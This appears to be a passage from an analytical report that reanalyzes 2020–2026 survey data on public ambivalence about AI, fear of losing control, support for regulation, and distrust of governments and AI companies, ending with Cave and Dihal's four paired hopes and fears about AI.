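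Many people still choose a noncommittal answer when they can. In YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), 35% of 2,177 Americans said that AI's effects on their own lives had been neither positive nor negative, the most common answer, and another 9% were not sure. But the question put positive and negative on a single scale, so some of the 35% may be ambivalent rather than indifferent.

### The smallest possible overlap

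Separate questions avoid this problem. For *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), Enock and Margetts surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025 through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies. Of these, 77.3% agreed that they felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of AI chatbots, and 69.6% that they felt worried about the potential risks.

The two totals add up to 146.9%, so at least 46.9% of respondents must have felt both. In general, if A% of people hold one attitude and B% hold another,

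smallest overlap = A + B − 100, or zero if that is negative,

largest overlap = the smaller of A and B.

If the two attitudes were unrelated, the overlap would be A × B / 100, which is 53.8% in the British survey. The true figure is probably a little lower, because the groups who were more enthusiastic (regular chatbot users, men and people on the political right) were also less worried. If more enthusiastic people are less worried overall, the overlap is between 47% and 54%. People who tend to agree with any statement would raise the overlap.

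Few other surveys have such high totals. In February 2026, 56% of Americans told the polling company Verasight that they felt at least some anxiety about AI, and 42% said they were excited (*AI adoption in 2026*, 2026). The table applies the formulas to these results and to the Quinnipiac and Ipsos figures from the previous section.

| Survey | Excited or enthusiastic | Worried, anxious or nervous | Smallest overlap | If unrelated | Largest overlap |
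|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enock and Margetts, UK | 77.3% | 69.6% | 46.9% | 54% | 69.6% |
| Quinnipiac, US, March 2026 | 35% | 80% | 15% | 28% | 35% |
| Verasight, US, February 2026 | 42% | 56% | 0% | 24% | 42% |
| Ipsos, Asia-Pacific, 2026 | 64% | 52% | 16% | 33% | 52% |
| Ipsos, Europe, 2026 | 39% | 50% | 0% | 20% | 39% |
| Ipsos, North America, 2026 | 29% | 65% | 0% | 19% | 29% |

When the minimum overlap is zero, some people may still feel both, but the totals cannot prove it. Verasight's February figures add to 98%, so they are compatible with no overlap or with every excited person being anxious. The regional figures from Ipsos are averages of several countries, and the guaranteed overlap could be larger in some of them.

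A small change in the totals can also guarantee some overlap. Verasight's *AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited* (2026) reports that by June, 72% of Americans agreed that they felt anxious about the rise of AI. If more than 28% are excited, some people must feel both.

The British minimum of 46.9% includes people with mild feelings. Respondents could strongly agree, somewhat agree, somewhat disagree or strongly disagree, with no neutral answer, so someone slightly interested in chatbots and slightly doubtful about them might well have agreed "somewhat" with both statements. Only 35.3% felt strongly enthusiastic and 30.8% felt strongly worried. The share who felt strongly both ways could be anywhere from zero to 30.8%, and would be about 11% if the two strong feelings were unrelated.

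The sample was also unusually familiar with chatbots. Enock and Margetts found that 93% had used one, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC. This probably inflated the enthusiasm, but it also reduced the worry, so the effect on the overlap may be small. About 68% of the sample used chatbots at least weekly, compared with 35% in the BBC study. Correcting for this difference, using the relationships Enock and Margetts report between chatbot use and each attitude, gives roughly 66% enthusiastic and 76% worried. The smallest possible overlap would then be about 42%.

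The choice of question seems to matter more. Enock and Margetts cite an earlier British survey, Ada-Turing, in which 63% considered these systems beneficial and 47% were concerned about their use. Those totals guarantee only that at least 10% held both views.

The same arithmetic can show how many enthusiasts also want rules. In The Verge's survey, 53% were at least as excited as they were anxious about AI's impact on society, and 76% agreed that AI development needed new regulations and laws, so at least 29% of respondents were in both groups. The survey also found that 38% agreed that AI would wipe out human civilization, but that share is too low to prove any overlap with the 53%.

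### Benefit and risk ratings in nine countries

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) is a study of support for military AI, but its survey also measured general views of AI in a way that is useful for studying ambivalence. Early in 2026, Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people online in each of nine countries, asking them to rate eight statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

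Four statements were about benefits: AI would bring economic growth, help governments plan and handle crises, help political parties communicate with voters, and help humanity deal with existential threats. The other four were about risks: AI would cause widespread unemployment, AI would help parties manipulate voters, people would lose control over their lives as AI took over decisions, and "unchecked AI development" could threaten humanity's existence.

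| Country | Average for benefits | Average for risks | Average for "unchecked AI development" |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.24 | 4.56 | 4.89 |
| Taiwan | 5.00 | 5.12 | 5.33 |
| Spain | 4.69 | 5.28 | 5.40 |
| United States | 4.55 | 5.30 | 5.59 |
| Italy | 4.45 | 4.99 | 4.85 |
| United Kingdom | 4.37 | 5.39 | 5.60 |
| Germany | 4.25 | 4.91 | 5.03 |
| France | 4.25 | 5.43 | 5.65 |
| Finland | 4.11 | 5.07 | 5.54 |

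In all nine countries, the averages for both benefits and risks were above the midpoint of 4. China was the only country where people agreed more with the benefits than with the risks. People agreed more with the statement about unchecked development than with the other three risks everywhere except Germany and Italy. The wording may partly explain the German result, because the German version said uncontrolled development "will" be an existential threat, while the other versions said it "could" be one, which is easier to accept.

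Even the milder version measures fear imperfectly, because it describes what could happen if nobody kept AI in check. A person who thinks governments have AI firmly under control could still agree with it.

Averages can hide a divided public, so the spread of answers also matters. If the answers follow a bell curve, about 64% of Americans gave benefits an average rating above 4, and about 84% did the same for risks. Those shares add up to 148%, so at least 48% of Americans would have rated both above 4. If the two ratings were unrelated, about 54% would have.

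This estimate is nearly the same as the British one, although the questions were different. It leaves out many people without a full opinion, because only 698 of the 1,000 Americans rated all four benefits and 769 rated all four risks. The estimate also falls to about 22% if people must average above 5 on both benefits and risks, assuming the two ratings are unrelated.

The ratings of perceived risk and perceived benefit seem to have been fairly independent. Jungherr and colleagues report a variance inflation factor of 1.18 for perceived risk, which means that perceived benefit and all the other predictors in their analysis together explained only about 15% of the variation in perceived risk (1 − 1/1.18). The correlation between the two ratings therefore cannot be much stronger than 0.39 in either direction.

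That is weaker than the −0.64 in the large German survey by Brauner and colleagues, probably because their participants rated the risk and usefulness of the same scenarios. Jungherr's respondents rated benefits and risks that were mostly about different things.

Jungherr and colleagues expected people who saw more risk in AI to oppose its military use. Instead, each extra point of perceived risk went with 0.10 points more support on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.45 for each extra point of perceived benefit. They suggest that some people fear AI because they think it is powerful, and want their own country's military to have it for the same reason. The result may also reflect close attention to AI or a tendency to agree with everything, the explanations for a similar result in the Chinese survey.

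### Sorting people into groups

Latent class analysis looks for groups of people with similar answers instead of setting a cutoff for each question. Suppose a population contains two groups. In one, with 60% of the people, each person has a 90% chance of saying they are excited and an 80% chance of saying they are worried. In the other, those chances are 20% and 30%. The method assumes that, within a group, a person's answer to one question is unrelated to their answer to another. The share of the population who say they are both excited and worried is then

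0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.456.

Almost all of this 45.6% comes from the larger group, so someone who reports both feelings has a 95% chance of belonging to it.

In a real study, researchers start with only the answers. A computer searches for the group sizes and probabilities that would make those answers most likely, and repeats the search for two groups, three groups and so on. The researchers then choose how many groups to keep and what to call them, so two studies can use the word "ambivalent" for very different people.

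*Whose AI?* (Bao, Krause and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to how 2,700 Americans saw the risks and benefits of AI. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) dates that survey to 2020 and gives the size of each group.

| Group | Share | What its members saw in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 33.3% | Risks that outweighed the benefits |
| Ambivalent | 28.5% | High risks and high benefits |
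| Tepid | 24.0% | Slightly more benefits than risks |
| Ambiguous | 7.5% | Moderate risks and moderate benefits |
| Indifferent | 6.6% | Low risks and low benefits |

"Ambivalent" here means objective ambivalence. The ambivalent, ambiguous and indifferent groups would probably all tend to choose the middle option on a bipolar question. Together they make up 42.6% of the sample, close to the 45% who told Pew in November 2021 that they were equally concerned and excited. About two-thirds of the 42.6% were ambivalent, also close to the ratio in The Verge's survey. The match could be luck, since some people with lukewarm views would choose the middle too, but it supports the idea that most people in Pew's middle group have mixed feelings.

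Rafe and colleagues analyzed 5,255 people's answers to nine questions from Pew's August 2024 survey. Six measured concern about biased decisions, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, weaker human connection and job losses. The other three were Pew's question about concern and excitement, one about trusting AI with important decisions, and one about whether regulation had gone too far or not far enough. None measured how much good people thought AI might do, so the analysis could not identify people who saw both high benefits and high risks.

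"Mostly unworried" would be a better name for the class that Rafe and colleagues call "AI Ambivalent," which makes up 10.6% of adults. It was the least concerned of the four classes. For each of the six risks, its members had a 46% to 63% chance of being "not too" or "not at all" concerned. They were also the most likely to trust AI (38%) and to be more excited than concerned (44%). Rafe and colleagues justify the name by saying the group's varied answers suggest uncertainty, but being unsure about AI is different from having mixed feelings about it.

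The other three classes differ mainly in how worried their members are. The typical answer to the six questions about risks was "somewhat concerned" among the Moderate Skeptics (17.5%), "very concerned" among the Concerned Pragmatists (42.8%) and "extremely concerned" in the class named Extreme Alarm (29.1%). Rafe and colleagues argue that the classes differ in kind and not just in degree, but their data do not fully support this, because the four classes look much like four levels on one scale of concern. The method also assumes that answers are unrelated within each class, yet many answers to questions with the same response options were still related. Some of the classes may therefore partly reflect people's habits in using a five-point scale.

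The study is more useful for showing that most people who chose Pew's middle answer, "equally" concerned and excited, were not indifferent to the dangers of AI. Among the Concerned Pragmatists, 54% said they were more concerned than excited, as did 73% of the Extreme Alarm class. The rest of these two classes make up about 28% of all adults. Few of them can have been mainly excited, since only 11% of all adults were, and nearly half of those were in the "AI Ambivalent" class. That leaves at least 21% of adults who answered "equally" but belonged to a class whose typical member was very or extremely concerned about specific risks. They are more than half of the 38% who gave that answer in 2024. However, the nine questions cannot show whether their excitement was just as strong.

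A survey in Hong Kong found a large middle group but little evidence that its members were ambivalent. In June 2023, Lau, Shum and colleagues gave Schepman and Rodway's General Attitudes scale to 750 smartphone users aged 45 or older (*Admiration, Skepticism, Indecisiveness?*). Latent profile analysis, the version of the method for numerical scores, placed 69.3% of them in a group that the researchers named "Indecisiveness." Its members had moderate scores for positive attitudes, negative attitudes and how powerful they thought AI was compared with humans.

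Moderate scores can come from mild ambivalence, indifference or lack of knowledge. AI seldom came up in focus groups with similar people, so lack of interest plausibly explains many of the moderate scores. The few participants who mentioned AI admired its ability to find information and worried about fraud.

Lau and colleagues also found that people who saw AI as powerful were not necessarily afraid of it. Their "Admiration" group (18.4%) rated AI as highly powerful and scored high on positive attitudes and low on negative ones, while the skeptics (12.3%) thought AI was less powerful. The admirers still had some worries about technology in general and felt less secure with it than the middle group did.

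### One population, several figures

The estimates would differ even if every survey had questioned the same people. Imagine 100 people with the following feelings about AI.

| People | Excitement | Worry |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Strong | Strong |
| 25 | Moderate | Strong |
| 10 | Strong | Moderate |
| 20 | None | Strong |
| 10 | Strong | None |
| 10 | Slight | Slight |
| 5 | None | None |

The number of people who hold both attitudes depends on what is measured. Asking about excitement and worry separately would identify 55 people who are at least moderately excited and at least moderately worried. A pollster who published only the totals, 65 excited and 75 worried, could show only that at least 40 people felt both. With The Verge's question, 30 people would fall in the "equally" group, including ten with only slight feelings. With Pew's question, up to 35 would, because it has no separate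 answer for the five indifferent people. Only 20 people feel strongly both ways.

| Estimate | Source | Whom it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | The Verge, 2023 | People equally excited and anxious, without those who feel neither |
| 37% | Pew Research Center, 2026 | People equally concerned and excited, with many who feel little of either |
| 47% to 54% | Enock and Margetts, 2025 | People at least somewhat enthusiastic and somewhat worried about chatbots |
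| 15% to 35% | Quinnipiac, 2026 | People at least somewhat excited and somewhat concerned about AI |
| 28.5% | Bao and colleagues, 2020 | People who see high benefits and high risks |
| 10.6% | Rafe and colleagues, 2024 | The least worried class, despite its name |
| 69.3% | Lau and colleagues, 2023 | Older smartphone users in Hong Kong with moderate views |

The surveys also asked about different things, which could help explain the gap between their results. In Enock and Margetts' study, 77% of British respondents were enthusiastic about the possible benefits of chatbots, which most respondents had used. Quinnipiac asked Americans about AI in general, and 35% were excited. Excitement is also a stronger word than enthusiasm about possible benefits. National differences are a less likely explanation, since Ipsos found Britons and North Americans equally excited about AI.

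The British survey and the American ratings in the nine-country study both suggest that about half of people with an opinion have at least mild hopes and mild worries about AI. Fewer people feel strongly on both sides. In the British survey, that share is at most 31%, and would be about 11% if the two feelings were unrelated. The stricter American estimate is 22%, and Bao's ambivalent group is 28.5%. This evidence doesn't support an estimate more precise than about one in ten to three in ten.

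Even that range includes people with any kind of worry about AI. Someone who loves chatbots but fears they give wrong medical advice counts the same as someone who loves them but fears AI will escape human control. Jungherr's survey asked each person about both economic growth and unchecked development, so counting the people who agreed with both statements would more directly measure enthusiasm combined with fear of AI's power.

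## Fear of losing control and support for regulation

Unlike general questions about excitement and concern, a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll asked about who controls AI and whether anyone should. It found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned and 35% who were somewhat concerned. Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all.

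AI could threaten human survival without humans losing control of it. Someone could be very concerned that terrorists will use AI to design a virus, for example, without believing that any system will act on its own. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Another 2% volunteered that there would be no harm, and 12% had no opinion. Some people who chose human misuse may also fear autonomous agents, so the share who fear them may be higher than 33%.

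Only 3% of Americans had a lot of trust in the people who run AI companies and 21% had some, while 29% had not much and 45% had none. Most Americans also supported regulation. It was important to 91% that the United States establish guardrails for AI, including 74% who thought it very important. Making AI developers meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" had the support of 86%, while 9% were opposed.

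Quinnipiac also asked what American AI companies should do about the pace of development, and offered four answers. The most popular, at 47%, was to slow down. Another 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two answers or had no opinion. Twelve days earlier, CBS News had also concluded from its own poll that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

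*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported similar views from a probability sample of 2,140 adults. The AP-NORC Center, a joint project of the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, interviewed them from September 24 to 28. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too fast (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans), and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important government priority, with little difference between the parties.

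Hardly anyone would tell an interviewer that human control of AI is unimportant, so the figure is more informative when compared with those for the other goals on the list. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that protecting workers scored about as high as human control. About half of adults gave the same importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer gave it to competing with China, which is the president's main argument against a slowdown.

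In early 2026, six in ten registered voters already felt that the use of AI was moving too quickly, according to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*. The calls for a slowdown that September can therefore explain only a little of the unease about speed.

### How the fear ranks among others

Loss of control is less prominent when people can choose from a long list of harms. The largest survey of this kind is the Anthropic Public Record, from the AI developer Anthropic (2026). In November and December 2025, YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over from its online panel. Respondents marked which of 20 possible harms concerned them personally and rated how worried they were on a five-point scale. Anyone who chose the second point, "somewhat worried," or higher counted as worried.

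Job loss worried 64% of respondents, cognitive dependency (relying on AI so much that they can't think for themselves) worried 56%, and misinformation worried 52%. No other harm worried a majority. Respondents cited criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue." Every harm on the list worried at least a quarter of respondents, so rogue AI must have worried between a quarter and a half.

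This order does not fit the prediction from research on dread that dependence should worry people less than loss of control. Part of the reason may be that Anthropic counted mild and intense worries the same, so a mild worry that most people share outranks a terror that a third of them feel. The question about dependency was also about people's ability to think, which is a more personal concern than a society that can no longer run without AI. And the survey came before the events of summer 2026, which may have moved rogue AI up the list.

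The fear of dependence on AI seems to be about the future or about other people. About a fifth of those who worried about dependence said they would feel significant disruption if AI became unavailable tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who did not worry. People who used AI every day at work were also less likely to worry about dependence (46%) than people who never used it at work (62%).

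How a pollster groups the harms can change which one ranks first. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from a progressive polling project, combined cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity into one concern about safety and security. When people picked their top two concerns, they chose this one most often (44%), ahead of the economy and society (35% each). Anthropic's list includes the same fears as separate items.

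The Minnesota truck driver who brought up *Terminator* had several of these fears, but he told Ortutay and Sanders he was most afraid that people, including him, would lose their jobs. He could imagine self-driving trucks running up and down his interstate around the clock.

Fear of concentrated power is widespread too. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) cites a March 2025 YouGov poll in which 74% of adults were concerned that AI could concentrate power in technology companies, while 37% were concerned that it could end the human race.

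That 37% is also about half of the 73% who told Quinnipiac they were concerned about human survival. Opinion may have changed in the 18 months between the polls, but saying that AI could "potentially threaten" survival is also a much weaker claim than saying it will end the human race. The figure is lower still when people are asked how likely extinction is. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled for the magazine The Argument in May and June 2026 thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Across these polls, between about a quarter and three-quarters of respondents fear for human survival, depending on how strong a fear the question asks about.

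### Whether enthusiasts want rules too

Most people who are hopeful about AI in their own lives also want safety rules for it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 34% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, and 86% supported independent safety standards. At least 20% must therefore have held both views, which is more than half of the hopeful group.

Other surveys report the answers of users and enthusiasts directly. In October 2026, Navigator Research found that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, six points more than in December 2025, and 12% wanted less. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked a probability-based panel twice in 2026, from February to March and June to July, whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. The table shows the share of each group who wanted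 more regulation or thought the government had done too little.

| Survey | Group | Share of the group | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg, February–March 2026 | Heavy users | 60% | 65% |
| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | Heavy users | 63% | 68% |
| Navigator, October 2026 | Frequent users | 62% | 66% |
| Navigator, October 2026 | People who love AI | 57% | 66% |
| Annenberg, February–March 2026 | People expecting a very positive impact | 43% | 65% |

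Heavy users in Annenberg's surveys had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month. The summer survey included 483 of them. The margin of error for that group is between 5 and 6 points after weighting, so a majority of heavy users almost certainly thought the government had done too little. They were also less likely than people who had not used AI in the past month to say it had done too much (6% compared with 13%).

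But people who use AI a lot are not always enthusiastic about it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a positive impact on the country over the next ten years, and 29% expected a negative one. Some of them may use AI mainly because their employer requires it. Results for people who like AI or expect good things from it are therefore a better test of whether enthusiasm coexists with support for rules.

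Demand for rules is weaker among people who are more optimistic about AI, but still considerable. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's release on the spring survey, 83% of people who expected AI's impact to be very negative said the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 57% of those who expected equal amounts of good and bad and 43% of those who expected a very positive impact. Another 53% of this last group thought the current level of regulation was about right, which leaves at most about 4% who could have thought there was too much.

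The very optimistic made up 7% of the sample, or roughly 90 people, so the margin of error for this group is about 13 points. Their 43% is therefore compatible with the 57% that Navigator Research found among people who love AI. Around half of enthusiasts seem to want more rules, and most of the others seem content with the existing ones.

AI experts know more about AI than the public and are far more enthusiastic about it. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, compared the two groups for the Pew Research Center in 2024. Among the experts, 47% were more excited than concerned about AI and 15% were more concerned than excited. Yet, like the public, more of them worried that the US government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. One expert at a nonprofit wanted limited regulation so that the country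 could compete, but added that "for us not to have guardrails around [AI], to me, is wild."

*To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026) reports that 58% of the public thought the government had not gone far enough in regulating AI, while 21% thought it had gone too far. But Pew asked what people worried the government would do, not what they thought of its actions so far. The difference matters because a person satisfied with today's rules may still doubt that the government will keep up.

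In Anthropic's survey, about 6% of Americans used AI every day both at work and in their personal lives. Of these, 74% said the government should be involved in the development and regulation of AI, compared with 71% of the whole sample. The question was broad enough that someone who wanted the government to fund AI research could say yes without wanting any new restrictions. The same daily users were markedly less likely than others to want AI development slowed or stopped, so people who rely on AI may be willing to accept oversight but not limits on the pace of development.

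### Support on condition of oversight

These results may mean that many people support AI only on the condition that someone oversees it, and would reject it without rules. The figures on regulation do not establish this by themselves, because opponents of AI also want more rules, and enthusiasts who want more rules may still support AI if none are introduced.

Questions that include having no AI as an option provide better evidence. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 to choose between policies for advanced AI. Whenever mandatory safety and security standards were an option, voters preferred them to both no regulation and a ban. If the public simply disliked AI, voters should have found a ban more attractive.

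In the Future of Life Institute's autumn 2025 poll of 2,000 adults, 17% said that nobody should ever develop "expert-level" AI, and 40% wanted a halt until it was proven safe and controllable. The 40% come closest to conditional supporters, though some may have chosen that answer because they expect that this will never be proven.

No amount of oversight would satisfy some people. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025. About 27% at least somewhat agreed that creating AI is wrong regardless of the potential benefits, while 50% disagreed. Their objection resembles the moral veto in the Eurobarometer studies of biotechnology. But 61% supported research involving AI, and 70% thought that using AI in science and technology would have unintended harmful consequences. At least 31% must therefore have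 held both views, like the risk-tolerant supporters of biotechnology.

People's behavior seems much less conditional on regulation than their opinions are. The heavy users who told Annenberg that the government had done too little were still using AI many times a month. They may think that their own use doesn't affect how safe AI is, or that the dangers lie in future systems rather than the chatbot they have now. Conditional support therefore fairly describes the policy many people prefer, but there is little evidence that they would withdraw their support if the condition went unmet.

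To test whether people's support for AI depends on oversight, researchers could describe the same AI system to two random groups, tell only one of them that independent inspectors can switch it off, and ask both whether the company should release it. If many more people said yes in the group told about the inspectors, that would suggest their support does depend on oversight.

### Naming a cost

Support for AI rules remains high even when pollsters mention a drawback. Quinnipiac found that 91% considered guardrails important when the question mentioned no drawback, and 86% supported independent standards when the question mentioned slower development. In October 2025, Gallup found that 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on why public concern has led to so little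 legislation.

However, "even if it slows down AI development" is a poor example of a drawback, because the 64% of Americans who already think AI is developing too fast would see slower development as a second benefit.

In a Fox News poll reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025), eight in ten registered voters chose a careful approach, to manage the potential risks, over rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. They did so even though falling behind China is a drawback that more people might want to avoid. The AI Policy Institute went further and tried to pair most of its policy options with the strongest objection to each, and respondents still preferred mandatory standards. But the institute campaigns for such standards, and an opponent might have written stronger objections.

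These results partly answer the doubt. Support for regulation holds up when questions mention slower progress and foreign competition, but those are losses to the country that few respondents would feel personally. A more demanding question would put people's own hopes at stake. In Anthropic's survey, 48% ranked curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's among their top three hopes for AI, more than chose anything else. Of the 13 areas Annenberg asked about, medical research was the only one where more people expected AI to do good than harm (57% compared with 16%). A pollster could ask whether people would accept waiting five more years for a new treatment so that regulators could test the AI systems involved. Support for regulation would be far more impressive if it stayed at 80% on that question.

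### Agreement with any sensible statement

People's tendency to agree with almost any statement may also inflate support for "guardrails" and "safety standards," which sound reasonable. A Future of Life Institute poll shows signs of this. In it, 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development of advanced AI, and 64% supported an immediate pause until developers prove it safe. At least 37% must have supported both, although a company cannot develop AI slowly while pausing. These respondents may have meant that either would be better than the current race.

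Questions that offer opposing answers remove most of this agreement bias, because there is no single statement to agree with, and they show lower support for regulation. In Annenberg's summer survey, 68% said the government had done too little and 8% said too much. Navigator Research found 66% for more regulation and 12% for less, and Pew's earlier figures were 58% and 21%. The questions differ too much to attribute the whole drop from 86% or 91% to agreement bias, but a cautious estimate of support for more regulation is roughly 60% to 70%.

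The same habit can make the public look enthusiastic. *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* (Barrab, 2026) reports on a July 2026 HarrisX poll in which 72% of registered voters agreed that AI could help people spend less time on repetitive tasks, and 71% agreed that it was the start of a new industrial revolution. In the same poll, 56% had a favorable view of AI overall and 36% had an unfavorable one. A person who fears AI can still agree that it will save time or cause an industrial revolution.

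### A low priority

People can want rules for AI without caring much about them. In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought AI would probably drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Voters who expected extinction but didn't name AI made up 25% of the total. So only about 7% of voters who expected extinction put AI in their top two, compared with 5% or 6% of other voters. The figures are rounded, but the difference is small.

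It would be strange to be certain that AI will kill everyone yet care more about grocery prices. Some respondents may have answered quickly, without having considered the question before. Others may expect extinction only in the distant future, or think that no politician can prevent it. Respondents were also limited to two issues, which leaves little room for anything besides the economy and whatever else is in the news.

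Over the following months, more people named AI as a priority. When Navigator Research asked people to choose five issues for the president and Congress to focus on, 7% included AI in December 2025, 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. No other issue's share rose as much that year. By October, AI was level with crime and taxes but still far behind the cost of living (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and health care (41%). The timing suggests that the break-in and the industry's calls for a slowdown made AI more important to voters.

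According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71% of voters prefer candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. A voter can have this preference, all else being equal, and still choose a candidate because of inflation, so the figure doesn't measure how many would change their vote over AI.

Most people seem to have a fairly stable opinion about AI, even though few of them would base a vote on it. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both of its 2026 surveys, about four months apart, and the correlation between their two answers on AI's expected impact was 0.64. The share who thought the government had done too little also barely changed.

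### Distrust of the regulators

Many of the Americans who want more regulation have little faith in the government that would carry it out. In Pew's 2024 survey, McClain and colleagues found that 62% of the public and 53% of experts had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. Since 58% of the public worried that regulation would not go far enough, at least 20% must have held both views. Among Republicans, the share was at least 25%.

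The distrust does not depend on who is president. Pew asked its question under Joe Biden, and Fox News found almost the same level under Donald Trump, when 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. That share has been largely stable since 2023. Ortutay and Sanders reported that 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

Neither party has won the public's confidence on AI. When Quinnipiac asked voters which party would handle AI better, 42% chose the Democrats and 29% the Republicans, while 13% volunteered that there was no difference. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% said they could trust neither party, and Labow reported that 23% chose the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. The Democrats' clear lead in the Quinnipiac poll may mostly reflect voters who had no strong view on AI but had to name a party.

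People distrust the companies at least as much as they distrust the government. In Pew's survey, 59% of the public and 55% of experts lacked confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Among the experts, 39% of those working at companies lacked confidence, compared with 60% of those at universities. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% the year before. Someone who distrusts the government can still reasonably prefer flawed regulation to none if they distrust the companies even more.

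In two surveys, more people trusted independent experts to oversee AI than trusted government or AI companies. Navigator Research asked people to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. Independent experts from outside the government and the industry came first (48%), followed by a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration (33%). AI companies and an international organization each got 21%, and 17% trusted none of the options. In Anthropic's survey, 43% trusted independent experts to make decisions about AI, compared with 20% for the federal government, 20% for international bodies, and 15% for AI companies.

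Experts can fine a company or shut down a data center only if a law gives them the power, so this preference still depends on government. Legal liability depends on it less, because people harmed by AI can sue its developer without waiting for a regulator to act. When Anthropic asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, the most popular choice was holding companies legally liable for harm, which 47% of respondents put in their top three, ahead of prioritizing safety over growth (44%), independent watchdogs with real power (29%) and slowing development for safety (27%).

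Demand for government action is also narrower than the headline figures suggest. Majorities favored more than a minimal government role in only two of the eight areas Anthropic asked about, privacy (56%) and child safety (52%). Both are about harms from today's AI products, so a law that satisfied these majorities might do nothing to keep a more powerful system under control.

Public disagreement about which level of government should regulate AI is milder than it may appear in Washington. In Annenberg's spring survey, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead, 15% wanted the states to, and a third were not sure. People who want regulation have often not thought about how it would work.

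### Polls with a sponsor

Several of these polls come from organizations with a stake in the results. The Future of Life Institute organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and the AI Policy Institute campaigns for regulation. Anthropic sells AI but has proposed mandatory safety testing and government power to block dangerous systems, so a finding that the public wants oversight also supports its policy position. Even without fabricating data, a sponsor can influence a poll by choosing the definitions, the answer options and which results to put first.

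The Future of Life Institute gave respondents short descriptions of expert-level and superhuman AI and asked about both benefits and risks. Few people have a settled view of superhuman AI, so these descriptions may have strongly influenced their answers. The institute also contrasted regulation with "fast, unregulated" development, which only 5% supported. That wording gave the option little appeal, and a supporter of the industry might have called it "innovation with existing consumer protections" instead.

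Comparison with other pollsters is the best check. On regulation in general, the campaigners' results are not unusual.

| Survey | Wants more or stronger regulation | Wants less or opposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | 73% | 12% |
| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | 68% | 8% |
| Navigator, October 2026 | 66% | 12% |

Support for a halt is much less consistent across polls. Just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause in the poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025). In Quinnipiac's poll a year later, after industry leaders had called for a slowdown, 30% wanted companies to stop until their systems' safety could be evaluated. The institute asked whether people supported a pause, whereas Quinnipiac also let them choose slowing down, and 47% did. Many people who support a pause may only want development to slow down.

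Because Anthropic is an AI company, its poll should also be checked against others. Its finding that just 15% of Americans trust AI companies is unflattering to the company and agrees with the low trust found in other polls. Quinnipiac also found that people fear misuse more than rogue AI, using a different sample and a very different question. Anthropic's ranking of 20 harms can't be checked this way because the other surveys offered different lists.

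## Stories, interviews and open answers

People answering a poll can usually choose only from the hopes and harms the pollster listed. In open answers, interviews and citizens' panels, they can bring up their own hopes and fears and explain how they relate. But researchers then have to decide which answers mean the same thing, and a person may have a fear without mentioning it.

### Four hopes and four fears

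Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal of the University of Cambridge studied more than 300 news articles, literary works and films and concluded that four common hopes about AI each come with a fear. They called the first pair ease and obsolescence, because AI might free people from tedious work but leave them unneeded. In the second, immortality and inhumanity, AI might let people live forever but make them more machine than human. In the third, gratification and alienation, an AI that was a perfect friend could make human company seem disappointing. In the fourth, dominance and uprising, AI weapons might protect a country until they turned on its own people.

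The last pair is closest to the fear that AI will become too powerful. A weapon protects its owners best if it is stronger than anything the enemy has and can act without waiting for orders, but both qualities also make it harder for the owners to stop. Cave and Dihal saw this problem in all four hopes, arguing that "the conditions required to fulfil each hope also make a dystopian future possible."

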